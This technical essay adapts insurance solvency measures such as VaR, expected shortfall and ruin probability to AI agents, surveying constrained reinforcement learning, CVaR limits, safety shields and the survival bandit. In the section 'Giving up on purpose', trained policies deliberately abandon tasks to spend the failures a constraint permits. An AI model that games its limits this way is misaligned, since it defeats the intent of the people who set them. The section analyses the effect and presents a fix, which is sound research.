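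Suppose an insurer's model gives an expected shortfall of 100 million, and FINMA adds a scenario with a 0.2% chance of a loss of 500 million. The scenario makes up a fifth of the worst 1% of years, so the expected shortfall rises to at least 180 million.

The weak point is that somebody has to choose the 0.2%. A stress test avoids this by estimating only what would happen if the event occurred. An earlier FINMA rulebook, *Circular 2017/3 SST* (2016), also required insurers to calculate scenarios on the assumption that they took no measures after the event. This assumption is sensible for agents too, since an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

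Firms can also tailor their protection to the test rather than to the risks they face. The European Commission notes that some reinsurance contracts cover only the extreme scenarios in the standard formula and give little protection against smaller, more likely losses. The new regulation therefore ties any cut in required capital to the risk that the contract actually transfers. An AI agent optimised against a fixed list of scenarios might be similarly exposed to losses outside that list.

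### The choices for an AI deployer

A company setting a solvency rule for its agents would first have to choose a period. A year suits insurers because they publish annual accounts, but an agent can take 100,000 actions in that time. If failures are independent and any one causes ruin, a limit of 0.5% a year allows about one failure per 20 million actions. The company would also have to decide whether to check the reserve only at the end of the period or after every action. Checking after every action is much easier for software than for an insurer, whose liabilities take months to value.

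The 1-in-200 level is harder to justify. The EU chose it partly to match industry practice, and there's no reason the same number should suit an agent that handles medical records. A clean history is also weak evidence that a firm meets the standard. A firm with a true annual failure rate of 1 in 200 has a 90% chance of surviving 20 years, but a firm with a rate of 1 in 50 still has a 67% chance.

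The choice between VaR and expected shortfall depends mainly on who pays once the reserve is gone. If the agent can lose only the money in its own account, the frequency of ruin may be all that matters. If customers bear the remaining losses, a limit on frequency alone is a poor rule because it permits insurer A's kind of risk. Expected shortfall makes the company hold more in reserve as the possible damage grows, but it requires an estimate of losses that have never happened.

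Scenarios require less statistical work but more record-keeping. Suppose a shop runs 200 agents that each handle 40 complaints an hour and may refund up to $500 per complaint. If a faulty update makes every agent grant the maximum refund, and nobody notices for three hours, the shop pays out $12 million. The owner can work this out without knowing the probability of a faulty update, provided someone has recorded which agents share the update and how much each can spend. If $12 million is more than the reserve, the shop could cap total refunds per hour across all the agents.

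## Robots trained under a safety limit: constrained reinforcement learning

A cap on refunds per hour restrains an agent from outside. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually build the limit into training instead, so that the agent learns a policy that stays within it. Most of this work is on real or simulated robots, where a serious loss means a fall or a collision. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process.

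An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a threshold d. The task is to find the policy that

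maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1. A value below 1 makes later steps count for less. For a walking robot, the reward might be the distance covered, and the cost might be 1 for every step at which the robot leans too far.

Eitan Altman set out the theory in his book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). In 2017 Joshua Achiam and three colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which changes the policy in small steps so that estimates of its cost stay roughly valid from one update to the next. The framework is popular partly because it is convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the same methods can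 estimate both.

The best policy under such a limit may have to choose actions at random. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.5, in which the best policy picks between two first actions with equal probability. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but some runs exceed that.

### Adjusting the penalty

A simpler way to discourage accidents is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that this leaves the probability of an accident unknown. The operator of a chemical plant can set a penalty of 1,000 or 10,000 for an explosion, but cannot tell from either number how often the trained controller will cause one.

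The Lagrangian method fixes the permitted cost and searches for the penalty that achieves it. It trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and update it to increase reward minus λ times cost.
2. Measure the average cost of its runs.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is above d and lower it if the cost is below d, but never let it go below zero.

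Suppose the threshold d is 10, λ starts at 1, and the program raises λ by 0.05 for each unit of average cost above d and lowers it by the same amount for each unit below. If the first runs have an average cost of 14, λ rises to 1.2. If the updated policy then has an average cost of 8, λ falls to 1.1. Ideally, the loop settles where the average cost is exactly 10, or at λ = 0 if the policy with the highest reward already has an average cost of 10 or less.

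Geibel and Wysotzki used an early method similar to this loop to control a tank that feeds a distillation column. They gradually increased the weight on performance until the risk of leaving the permitted range reached its limit.

The loop's weakness is that it reacts to violations only after they happen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that Lagrangian methods strike a good balance given enough training and tuning, but can't guarantee safety at any given moment. This hardly matters in a simulator, but when an agent learns on real customers' accounts, every violation during training is a real loss.

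### Ruin as a cost of one

Three changes turn a ruin limit into an expected-cost limit, even though ruin depends on the path the reserve takes. The shop's agent, which buys stock from an account holding 10,000 dollars, can serve as an example.

The designer adds the account balance to the state and makes ruin final, so that when the balance reaches zero, the run moves to an end state in which nothing more happens. The designer then assigns a cost of 1 to the step into ruin and 0 to every other step.

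The total cost C of a run is now 1 if ruin happens by the horizon and 0 if it doesn't. It can't take any other value, because ruin can happen only once. Without discounting, therefore,

E[C] = 1 × P(ruin) + 0 × P(no ruin) = P(ruin),

and the limit E[C] ≤ ε is the same condition as P(ruin) ≤ ε. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for any set of error states that end a run. If the run has to continue after ruin, the designer can use a device that Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, describe: a yes-or-no variable in the state that records whether the run has ever been unsafe. The cost of 1 then falls due only when this variable changes from no to yes.

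So any algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes can, in principle, train an agent under a ruin limit. Because the balance is in the state, the policy can also take less risk as the money runs low. The conversion doesn't make the ruin probability any easier to estimate, though. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 simulated runs contain no ruin, leaving the algorithm no examples of it to learn from.

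The equality also requires γ = 1, while most practical algorithms discount. With γ = 0.99, ruin at step 100 counts as 0.37 and ruin at step 500 as only 0.0066. A policy certain to cause ruin at step 500 would therefore pass a limit of 1%. Training can also reduce the discounted cost by postponing ruin instead of preventing it.

Discounting makes estimates of success too cautious, whereas it makes estimates of ruin too optimistic. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated robots to reach a target without entering an unsafe area. If the robot needs T steps, discounting multiplies its estimated chance of success by γᵀ, so a reliable policy for a long task looks unreliable. They correct for this with an estimate of the average γᵀ over successful runs.

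### A humanoid and a drone

Experiments by Mestres and colleagues show that it is hard to train directly on a failure probability. They want a chance constraint because engineers usually state requirements such as avoiding collisions that way. The obvious training signal is one number per run that depends only on whether a violation occurred. They found that this signal tended to stall learning, possibly because it is so sparse, so they assign a cost at every step instead.

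In a run of n steps, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/n to a running total, and each safe step subtracts δ/n. Without discounting, the final total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the average total across runs is at most zero, the average number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability that a run contains any unsafe step.

The undiscounted rule comes from earlier work on chance constraints. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that a high average probability of being safe at each step is necessary but not sufficient for a whole run to be safe with high probability. If 99% of steps are safe, every 500-step run could still contain five unsafe steps. Dividing δ by the number of steps makes the condition sufficient.

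The resulting limit is safe but often much stricter than intended. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a stumble usually lasts 20 steps. The chance constraint would allow a stumble in one run out of 10, but a limit of 0.1 unsafe steps per run on average allows one in only 200. Penalizing an agent for every step its account spends below zero would cause the same problem. Counting only the first step below zero would give the probability of ruin, but the training signal would be sparse again.

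Mestres and colleagues trained four policies in simulation, three for a Unitree G1 humanoid and one for a Crazyflie drone. Each run lasted ten seconds.

| Task | What counts as safe | δ | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | base of the robot at least 0.67 m high, limited lean, pressure centred within the feet's support area | 0.1 | 500 |
| Squatting | base at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | 500 |
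| Crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | 500 |
| Drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 0.05 | 1,000 |

These limits are generous. If ten-second runs were independent, a 10% chance of a violation in each would mean a 47% chance of at least one violation in a minute of walking. But a violation here can be as mild as leaning too far or flying within ten centimetres of an obstacle.

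Their method, RSGF-RL, has no penalty to tune. In each round, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, proposes a change to the policy. The program uses simulated runs to estimate how this change would affect the safety cost. If the change passes a test designed to keep the policy within its limit, the program applies it unaltered. If not, the program substitutes the closest change that passes. When the policy is already over the limit, only changes that should reduce the cost can pass.

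Training took between about 520 and 790 million simulated steps per task, and the training curves are averages over five random seeds. In all three humanoid tasks, the method produced fewer violations than plain PPO with the same task reward. The walking and drone policies eventually earned about as much reward as PPO's, and the drone policy kept a low violation rate throughout training. PPO for the drone already included safety penalties, and making them larger destabilised its training.

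In the squatting task, which had the widest comparison, RSGF-RL did better than CPO on both safety and performance. It was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO and performed about as well. But PPO with a fixed penalty matched it on both when the penalty was the right size. The limit's advantage in this task was avoiding the search for that size, which varies a lot between tasks.

The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but Mestres and colleagues give no failure rate for the hardware. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below 5%, the drone would need to complete 59 flights in a row without one. For an agent with a ruin limit of one in 10,000, the same test would take about 30,000 runs without ruin.

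Their mathematical guarantee is too weak to fill this gap. They use γ = 0.99 because it worked better in practice, and they prove that under discounting the chance of a violation is at most δ times

κ = (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹).

For the humanoid's 500 steps, κ is about 30, so with δ = 0.1 the bound on the probability is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone, κ is about 2,300. Dividing the allowance for each step by κ would restore the guarantee and make training more cautious, but the listed settings don't include this correction.

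The discount probably did less harm than these numbers suggest. The program measures costs over segments of 24 or 32 steps, most of which begin partway through a run, so a fall in the ninth second isn't discounted for the full nine seconds. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments don't meet the theory's conditions on the number of simulated runs and the size of the updates, and that the robots were safer in practice than the guarantees imply.

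### Giving up on purpose

A policy can also lower its cost by using up the failures that a chance constraint permits. Schmid and colleagues give an example in which a system must succeed at least 25% of the time. Giving up has a cost of 0 and always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The lowest-cost policy that meets the limit chooses at random to try half the time, so it succeeds 25% of the time at an average cost of 0.5. Trying every time would double both the success rate and the cost.

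They found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time. Under the standard method, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. They instead minimised only the cost of safe runs, so the robot gained nothing by abandoning a delivery. Over 1,000 simulated runs, this lowered the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7.

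Ignoring the resources used in failed runs is reasonable for a quadcopter, because its battery use no longer matters once it has crashed. It is a poor rule for an agent that spends money, because someone has to cover the money it lost before ruin.

### A risk budget in the state

ProSh, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, aims to keep the agent within its limit both during and after training. It extends the state with a risk budget, which is the expected discounted cost the agent may still incur. The budget starts at d, or slightly less to leave a margin.

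At each step, the policy gives every action a probability and a share of risk. An action's share can't be smaller than the lowest future cost that could follow it, as estimated by a neural network called the critic. The average of the shares, weighted by the actions' probabilities and discounted by one step, can't exceed the current budget. If it does, a filter called a shield moves just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost to bring the average within the budget.

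Unlike a financial reserve, this budget can rise after bad luck. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 0.01 and the agent takes an action with a 1% chance of leading to an unavoidable cost of 1. If the agent avoids that outcome, the budget drops to 0. Otherwise it rises to 1, because the cost is now unavoidable and the average over both outcomes is still 0.01. Because the budget does not track the owner's bank balance, a designer using ProSh to limit ruin would have to add the balance to the state and assign a cost of 1 to ruin.

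The guarantee is that, at every stage of training,

expected discounted cost ≤ d + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. In the experiments γ is 0.995, so the extra term is 400Δ. With a threshold of 10, an error of 0.025 is enough to double the permitted cost, although discounted costs in these tasks can reach 200. For a ruin limit of 1%, an error of 0.000025 would do the same. Nobody can check the critic this closely in a large environment, because Δ includes its errors in states that the agent has never visited.

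ProSh performed better than this bound suggests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. In the four tasks that involve running within a speed limit or driving in a circle, its average cost stayed below the threshold, in some cases after a short initial period. In the two tasks that involve reaching a goal past hazards, its average cost also stayed below the threshold, but it earned less reward than CPO, which exceeded it. PPO-Saute, which restricts the cost of each run instead of the average, was safe in these two tasks but earned almost no reward.

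The guarantee covers only an average, so unlike a CVaR limit, it can't distinguish many small failures from a few large ones. The average is also the same whether a fleet's robots fail on different days or all at once. The proof that ProSh can find the best permitted policy applies only to deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result.

A later method limits the probability of breaking the safety rule instead of an expected cost. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try each action many times in a simulator and calculate a range for the probability of each result. They then design the shield for the worst values within these ranges. If the true probabilities all lie inside the ranges, which the experiments ensure with 95% confidence, the chance of breaking the safety rule stays below the chosen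 limit. This guarantee involves no discounting, so it is much closer to a ruin limit.

In tests on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pacman, these shields met the required level of safety. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed when it had few samples. With few samples, the cautious version's probability ranges can be so wide that no policy passes. It also needs a simulator and a set of safety-relevant states small enough to list.

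Rare disasters are the hardest case for this approach. The experiments used at most 20,000 trials of an action. If a disaster never occurs in that many trials, the 95% range for its probability still extends to about one in 5,400. At that probability, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent actions is 17%.

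## Training against the worst outcomes: CVaR limits

A policy can meet a limit on its average cost and still have very bad runs. *BCPPO* (2026) compares seven training methods on five simulated tasks. Of the 175 final policies, 18 kept their average cost within the budget while their CVaR, the average cost of their worst runs, exceeded it. A CVaR limit applies directly to the worst runs. But the worst 5% of runs change whenever the policy does, so a program can't pick them out once and train on them.

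Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids this:

CVaR(L) = min over z of { z + E[(L − z)⁺] / (1 − α) }.

Here α is the confidence level (95% for the worst 5% of runs), and (L − z)⁺ is the amount by which the loss L exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't.

In the 100 runs of the refund agent described earlier, the five worst losses were 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 40,000 dollars. With z = 1,000, the excesses over z add up to 45,000, or 450 per run. Dividing by 0.05 gives 9,000, and adding z gives 10,000, which is the average of the five worst losses. With z = 4,000 the result is 11,200, and no value of z gives less than 10,000.

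Raising z by a dollar adds a dollar to the first term and lowers the second term by the chance that a loss exceeds z, divided by 1 − α. The two effects cancel when exactly 5% of losses exceed z, so the best z is the VaR.

For a fixed z, the formula contains only an ordinary average over all runs. A program can estimate this average from simulations and reduce it by small changes to the policy, as with any expected loss. It can adjust z at the same time, so it doesn't need to know the VaR beforehand. A poor choice of z can only overestimate the CVaR, so if a policy meets the limit for some z, its true CVaR is also within the limit.

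### The algorithm of Chow and colleagues

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, added z to the Lagrangian loop, which raises a penalty λ when the cost is too high. Each round of their basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current policy.
2. Raise z if more than a share 1 − α of the runs lose more than z, and lower it if fewer do.
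3. Change the policy to reduce the average of each run's ordinary cost plus λ(L − z)⁺/(1 − α).
4. Adjust λ as in the original loop, but based on the estimated CVaR instead of the average cost.

Suppose α is 95%, z is 1,000 dollars and λ is 0.1. A run that loses 900 dollars has no penalty, but one that loses 3,000 has a penalty of 0.1 × 2,000/0.05 = 4,000. The algorithm updates z fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so z nearly settles before the policy changes much, and the policy nearly settles before λ changes much. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve.

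In one test by Chow and colleagues, an agent had up to 20 periods to buy something whose price had a 65% chance of doubling each period and otherwise halved. The 95% CVaR of its cost was limited to 3. Without the limit, the agent paid an average of 1.18 across all runs and 4.46 in the worst 5%. With the limit, both averages were 2.00, so the agent was more cautious than required and paid about 70% more on average. Chow and colleagues attributed this to local optima. A version that updates the policy after every step did better, with an average cost of 1.34 and a CVaR of 2.21.

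They also trained an agent under a chance constraint that allowed a cost of 3 or more in at most 5% of runs. The agent met this constraint, but its average cost in the worst 5% of runs was 4.01.

### One run in a hundred

Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated runs in this test, of which about 25,000 fall in the worst 5%. At the 99% level, the tail is only the worst 1% of runs, so a batch of 1,000 has ten tail runs, and a single extreme loss can dominate their average.

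*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate is proportional to 1/((1 − α)N), where α is the CVaR level and N is the number of runs. Estimating CVaR at the 99.9% level therefore takes about 50 times as many runs as at the 95% level for the same accuracy.

As with ruin, a batch of simulated runs can miss the rarest losses. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million dollars adds about 10,000 dollars to the 99% CVaR, but 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of missing that loss.

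The shortage is worse if the agent tries to maximise its CVaR instead of treating it as a limit. Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the usual method discards all but the worst runs, a problem known as "blindness to success". It learns nothing if those runs all have the same score.

Return capping, a method from 2025, treats every run that scores better than the VaR as if it had scored exactly the VaR. All runs then contribute to training, but the method requires the VaR of the best policy. Luo and Delage instead treat CVaR as an average of VaRs across the tail, each of which a program can learn step by step from every run.

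Luo and Delage tested this in a maze where the short route crosses a square with a highly random reward and a longer route avoids it. Each update used 20 runs, so the worst 10% was two runs. Ordinary CVaR training never learned a reasonable policy. Return capping scored well but did not always settle on the safe route, while the new method settled on it quickly. They have no proof that the VaR part converges on its own.

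Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, kept the average reward as the goal and CVaR as a limit, so good runs still count. They found Chow's policy update fragile in practice, so they restricted how far a few extreme runs can move the policy in one update and estimated the rest of an unfinished run instead of simulating it to the end.

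The policies were then tested on a real four-legged robot, with 15 trials per policy in each setting. On turf with soft cones hidden underneath, the policy trained for the worst 5% of cases succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 55% for plain PPO. On a ramp, it succeeded only 55% of the time because it sometimes failed to climb at all, while a policy trained for the worst 25% reached 70% and PPO 30%. With so few trials, these differences are imprecise. The limit also changed with the robot's recent performance during training, so the results support the claim that CVaR makes a robot sturdier more than the claim that it can hold an agent to a fixed amount of damage.

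Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, bounds the probability of a high cost using only the cost's mean and variance, so it doesn't have to estimate the tail. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To guarantee that the cost exceeds a limit at most 2% of the time, the inequality requires the limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

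On three simulated tasks with 30 random seeds each, Canary kept the violation rate at or below 2% in 100%, 87% and 87% of seeds. A comparable CVaR method did so in 0%, 87% and 53%. A policy that truly met the CVaR limit would also have met the 2% cap, so noisy estimates probably explain many of the CVaR method's failures. But Canary was more cautious and earned less reward on every task. It also loses its advantage when most runs have zero cost, as with rare disasters. For a cap of one in 10,000, it would need a margin of 100 standard deviations.

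Testing a finished policy is easier if the tester can query parts of the system separately. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) run a small pilot to find which parts affect the CVaR most, then run the remaining tests on those parts. For the shop's agent, this might mean testing large refunds thousands of times and greetings hardly at all.

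### Adding up limits

CVaR is subadditive, which means that for any two losses A and B,

CVaR(A + B) ≤ CVaR(A) + CVaR(B).

VaR does not have this property. Suppose two agents each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100 dollars. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. But the chance that at least one loses is 7.8%, so the 95% VaR of their combined loss is 100 dollars. The 95% CVaR is 80 dollars for each agent and 103 dollars for the two together, which is below the sum of 160 dollars.

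A regulator that uses expected shortfall, as Switzerland does, can therefore add up the figures for an insurer's branches, and the total will be no lower than the figure for the whole insurer. With VaR, a firm could reduce its required capital by splitting itself in two. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, also point out that VaR fails to reward diversification. Engineers can use subadditivity to divide an overall limit among subsystems and test each one separately. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that roboticists should choose risk measures by explicit properties like this one.

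A ruin limit has the same weakness as VaR, in that two agents together can need a larger reserve than the sum of what they need separately. Under a 5% cap on the probability of ruin, each of the two agents needs only a very small reserve on its own, but together they need more than 100 dollars.

### A plan that breaks the limit halfway

Whether a plan meets a CVaR limit can depend on when someone checks it. Suppose the shop's agent orders stock and must keep the 90% CVaR of its loss at or below 1,000 dollars. The supplier has a 10% chance of being late. If it is late, the agent can buy elsewhere for an extra 600 dollars or wait, with a 10% chance of losing 5,000 dollars in cancelled orders and a 90% chance of losing nothing.

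| | Wait if late | Buy elsewhere if late |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, seen from the start | $50 | $60 |
| 90% CVaR at the start | $500 | $600 |
| 90% CVaR once the supplier is late | $5,000 | $600 |

At the start, the worst 10% of cases are those in which the supplier is late. If the agent plans to wait, a tenth of these cases cost 5,000 dollars and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR is 500 dollars. Waiting is within the limit and better than buying elsewhere on both measures.

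Then the supplier is late. The worst 10% of the remaining cases now all cost 5,000 dollars, so waiting would break the limit and the agent has to buy elsewhere. The original plan already allowed for a late delivery, but recalculating the CVaR midway leaves the agent with the plan that looked worse on both measures at the start.

This problem is called time inconsistency, and the example follows one by Gagne and Dayan. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) relates it to Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal after the first step. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this principle.

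A cap on the probability of a large loss can also cause trouble partway through a plan. Waiting has a 1% chance of losing 5,000 dollars at the start and a 10% chance once the supplier is late, so it meets a 5% cap at first but exceeds it later. Buying elsewhere has the lower chance of a large loss at both times, so the ranking of the two plans doesn't change, whereas under CVaR it reverses. For the probability cap, carrying forward a risk budget, as ProSh does, is enough to fix the problem.

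One fix is for the agent to keep to its original plan, which amounts to changing the confidence level during the run. Every case with a late supplier was already in the worst 10%, so the agent should now compare the plain averages of 500 and 600 dollars, and wait. An owner who checks on the agent then may be alarmed that it accepts a 10% chance of losing 5,000 dollars.

The more common fix is to apply the risk measure recursively, working backwards from the end. Once the supplier is late, waiting has a CVaR of 5,000 dollars and buying elsewhere has one of 600 dollars. The calculation then treats these figures as certain losses if the supplier is late, and takes the CVaR again at the start, when the chance of lateness is 10%. The results are the same, so the agent plans to buy elsewhere and sticks to that plan.

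But the 5,000 no longer has a simple meaning. The average loss in the worst 10% of runs is 500 dollars, whereas the recursive figure describes the worst tenth of the worst tenth. After ten such stages, it could depend on one case in ten billion, so an owner can't check it by averaging the worst runs on record. In an extended version of Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent using recursive CVaR accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

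*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) also uses a recursive measure and warns against a simple series of one-period CVaR calculations. The paper's standard choice is the entropic risk measure, (1/γ) log E[e^(γL)], where a larger γ means more caution. This is the exponential average from Lundberg's inequality on a logarithmic scale. Applying it recursively gives the same number as applying it once to the total loss, so it avoids the problem above. But it is not subadditive, and it is infinite for heavy-tailed losses.

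### From CVaR to ruin

If the 99% CVaR of a loss is at or below the reserve u, the chance that the loss exceeds u is at most 1%. If more than 1% of runs lost more than u, the average of the worst 1% would also be more than u. For the 1% bound to include runs that lose exactly u, the CVaR has to be strictly below u. If a simulator stops each run at ruin and records a loss of exactly u, the CVaR can never exceed u, so a limit of "at or below u" would allow an agent that is ruined every time.

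This bounds the probability of ruin only if L is the largest net loss reached during the run. The agent that bought stock before selling it, for example, ended with a profit but was $11,000 down before the sale. The final loss and the largest loss are the same if the reserve can only shrink.

Chow and colleagues apply CVaR to the total cost of a run. Pan and colleagues note that CVaR methods generally measure accumulated results rather than the chance of staying safe throughout. A designer can adapt Chow's algorithm by adding the balance and the largest net loss so far to the state, and charging a cost only when that largest loss grows. In the stock example, the costs are 6,000, 5,000 and zero for the sale, for a total of 11,000. Like the cost of 1 for ruin, this method requires a discount factor of 1.

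Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, work directly with the probability of staying safe. They rewrite the probability of never leaving the safe states as an exponential average, built from the chance of staying safe at each step, and train one part of the controller to make that probability shrink as slowly as possible. This method minimises a long-run rate of failure, so it does not by itself cap the probability of failure over a chosen horizon.

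A 99% CVaR limit can also guarantee a ruin probability far below 1% if the owner sets it well below the reserve. Suppose the reserve is 10,000 dollars and the owner limits the CVaR of the largest net loss to 100 dollars. If one run in 10,000 lost the whole reserve, those losses alone would add 100 dollars to the CVaR, so the chance of ruin is at most one in 10,000.

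## An agent that must learn before it runs out of money: the survival bandit

Chow and colleagues trained their agent in 500,000 simulated runs, where its mistakes lost no real money. An agent that learns from real purchases pays for its mistakes out of its reserve, and once the reserve is gone it can't use what it has learned.

Suppose the online shop's agent places one order a day with either of two new suppliers. Each order makes or loses 100 dollars, and the agent starts with 1,000 dollars. Orders from one supplier make money 55% of the time, and orders from the other 50% of the time. The agent doesn't know the percentages or which supplier is better, and it can find out only by ordering.

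A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown odds. In the usual version, the agent plays a fixed number of rounds whatever happens. Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, proposed the survival bandit, in which gains and losses change a budget and play stops for good when the budget runs out. They asked how to define a good strategy in this setting and how an agent could find one.

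Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) answer much of this in *The Survival Bandit Problem*. Their agent has K options, a budget B and up to T rounds. Each option pays between −1 and 1 per round, with fixed odds and independent results. A single action can therefore lose at most one unit. For the shop, one unit is 100 dollars, so B is 10.

The agent tries to maximise its expected total payoff. Over a long horizon, this is roughly its chance of survival times what it would earn if it survived. The model sets no explicit limit on the probability of ruin, but a ruined agent loses all its later earnings. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) extends the model to AI agents whose reward is set by a designer. Near ruin, such an agent's incentives may differ from the designer's.

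### Why exploration is dangerous

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, larger for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, randomly draws a plausible set of odds based on the results so far and picks the option that would be best under those odds. Both sometimes try options that look poor, because those options may only have been unlucky. In an ordinary bandit this loses little, because the total loss from exploring can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

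In a survival bandit, even one bad choice at the start has a lasting cost. Suppose one option wins one unit 55% of the time and loses one unit otherwise, while the other wins only 45% of the time. An agent that starts with ten units and always plays the better option has a 13.4% chance of ever losing them all. If it plays the worse option once and then switches permanently, the chance is 14.0%. In an ordinary bandit, this mistake costs 0.2 units on average. In a survival bandit, the agent also loses its later earnings in the extra 0.5% of cases that end in ruin, which on average costs it about 540 units over a million rounds and twice as much over two million.

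Riou and colleagues use this effect to prove that no policy is best for every set of odds. With K options, any policy has at least one that it picks first with a probability of at most 1/K. If that option is the best, the policy often starts with a worse one, and its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that played the best option from the start would beat it, but that agent would do badly if the odds were reversed.

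They therefore look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every set of odds and better under some.

### The product bound

The main theorem is about options that pay −1, 0 or 1. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and −1 with probability q. An agent that starts with a budget of b units and plays only this option eventually runs out with probability (q/p)ᵇ if p is greater than q, and with certainty otherwise. Rounds that pay 0 delay the outcome but don't change these probabilities.

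Now divide the budget B into shares B₁, …, B_K, one for each option. The theorem compares any policy's ruin probability with the product

(chance that option 1 exhausts B₁) × … × (chance that option K exhausts B_K).

No policy can have a lower ruin probability than this for some odds without having a higher one for others.

An agent can achieve the product by keeping a separate purse for each option, returning each option's winnings to its own purse, and no longer playing an option once its purse is empty. Riou and colleagues call any policy of this kind EXPLOIT, and prove that all such policies with the same shares have the same ruin probability, whatever order they play the options in. Each option's results are like a shuffled deck of cards. The agent chooses which deck to draw from next but can't change the order of the cards, so the decks alone determine which purses would eventually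 run out. The agent is ruined only if all of them would, and because the decks are independent, its ruin probability is the product of the purses' probabilities of running out.

The lower bound comes from how a policy behaves during a losing streak. If every option loses money on average, any policy eventually runs out, having lost some share of its budget on each option. Favourable options can produce the same results through bad luck. The policy's choices depend only on the results, so it makes the same choices and loses the same shares. A designer can change the shares, for instance by making the agent abandon one option sooner than another, but every policy divides the loss among the options in some way.

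The product can also be written as

e^(−(B₁γ₁ + … + B_Kγ_K)),

where γ for each favourable option is log(p/q) and for any other option is zero. For a favourable option, γ is Lundberg's adjustment coefficient, the positive solution of E[e^(−γX)] = 1, where X is the payoff from one round. Because the agent loses one unit at a time, it can't overshoot zero, so the formula is exact where Lundberg's inequality gives only an upper bound.

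### The price of not knowing the odds

For the shop's better supplier, γ is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. An agent that knows which supplier is better is ruined with probability (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 13%. An agent that gives each supplier five units has a 37% chance of losing the better supplier's share. It will eventually lose the other share, because a budget staked on even odds always runs out. Its ruin probability is therefore 37%.

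| Share of the budget for the better supplier | Ruin probability with 1,000 dollars | Reserve needed for a 1% ruin limit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13% | 2,300 dollars |
| 80% | 20% | 2,900 dollars |
| 50% | 37% | 4,600 dollars |
| 20% | 67% | 11,500 dollars |

With an equal split, the owner needs twice the reserve when the odds are unknown. With ten suppliers, only one of them favourable, the owner would need ten times the reserve. But if both of the shop's suppliers won 55% of the time, splitting would require no extra reserve, since the chance of losing both halves would be 37% × 37%, which is again 13%. The extra reserve is needed to cover the money spent on finding out that an option is bad.

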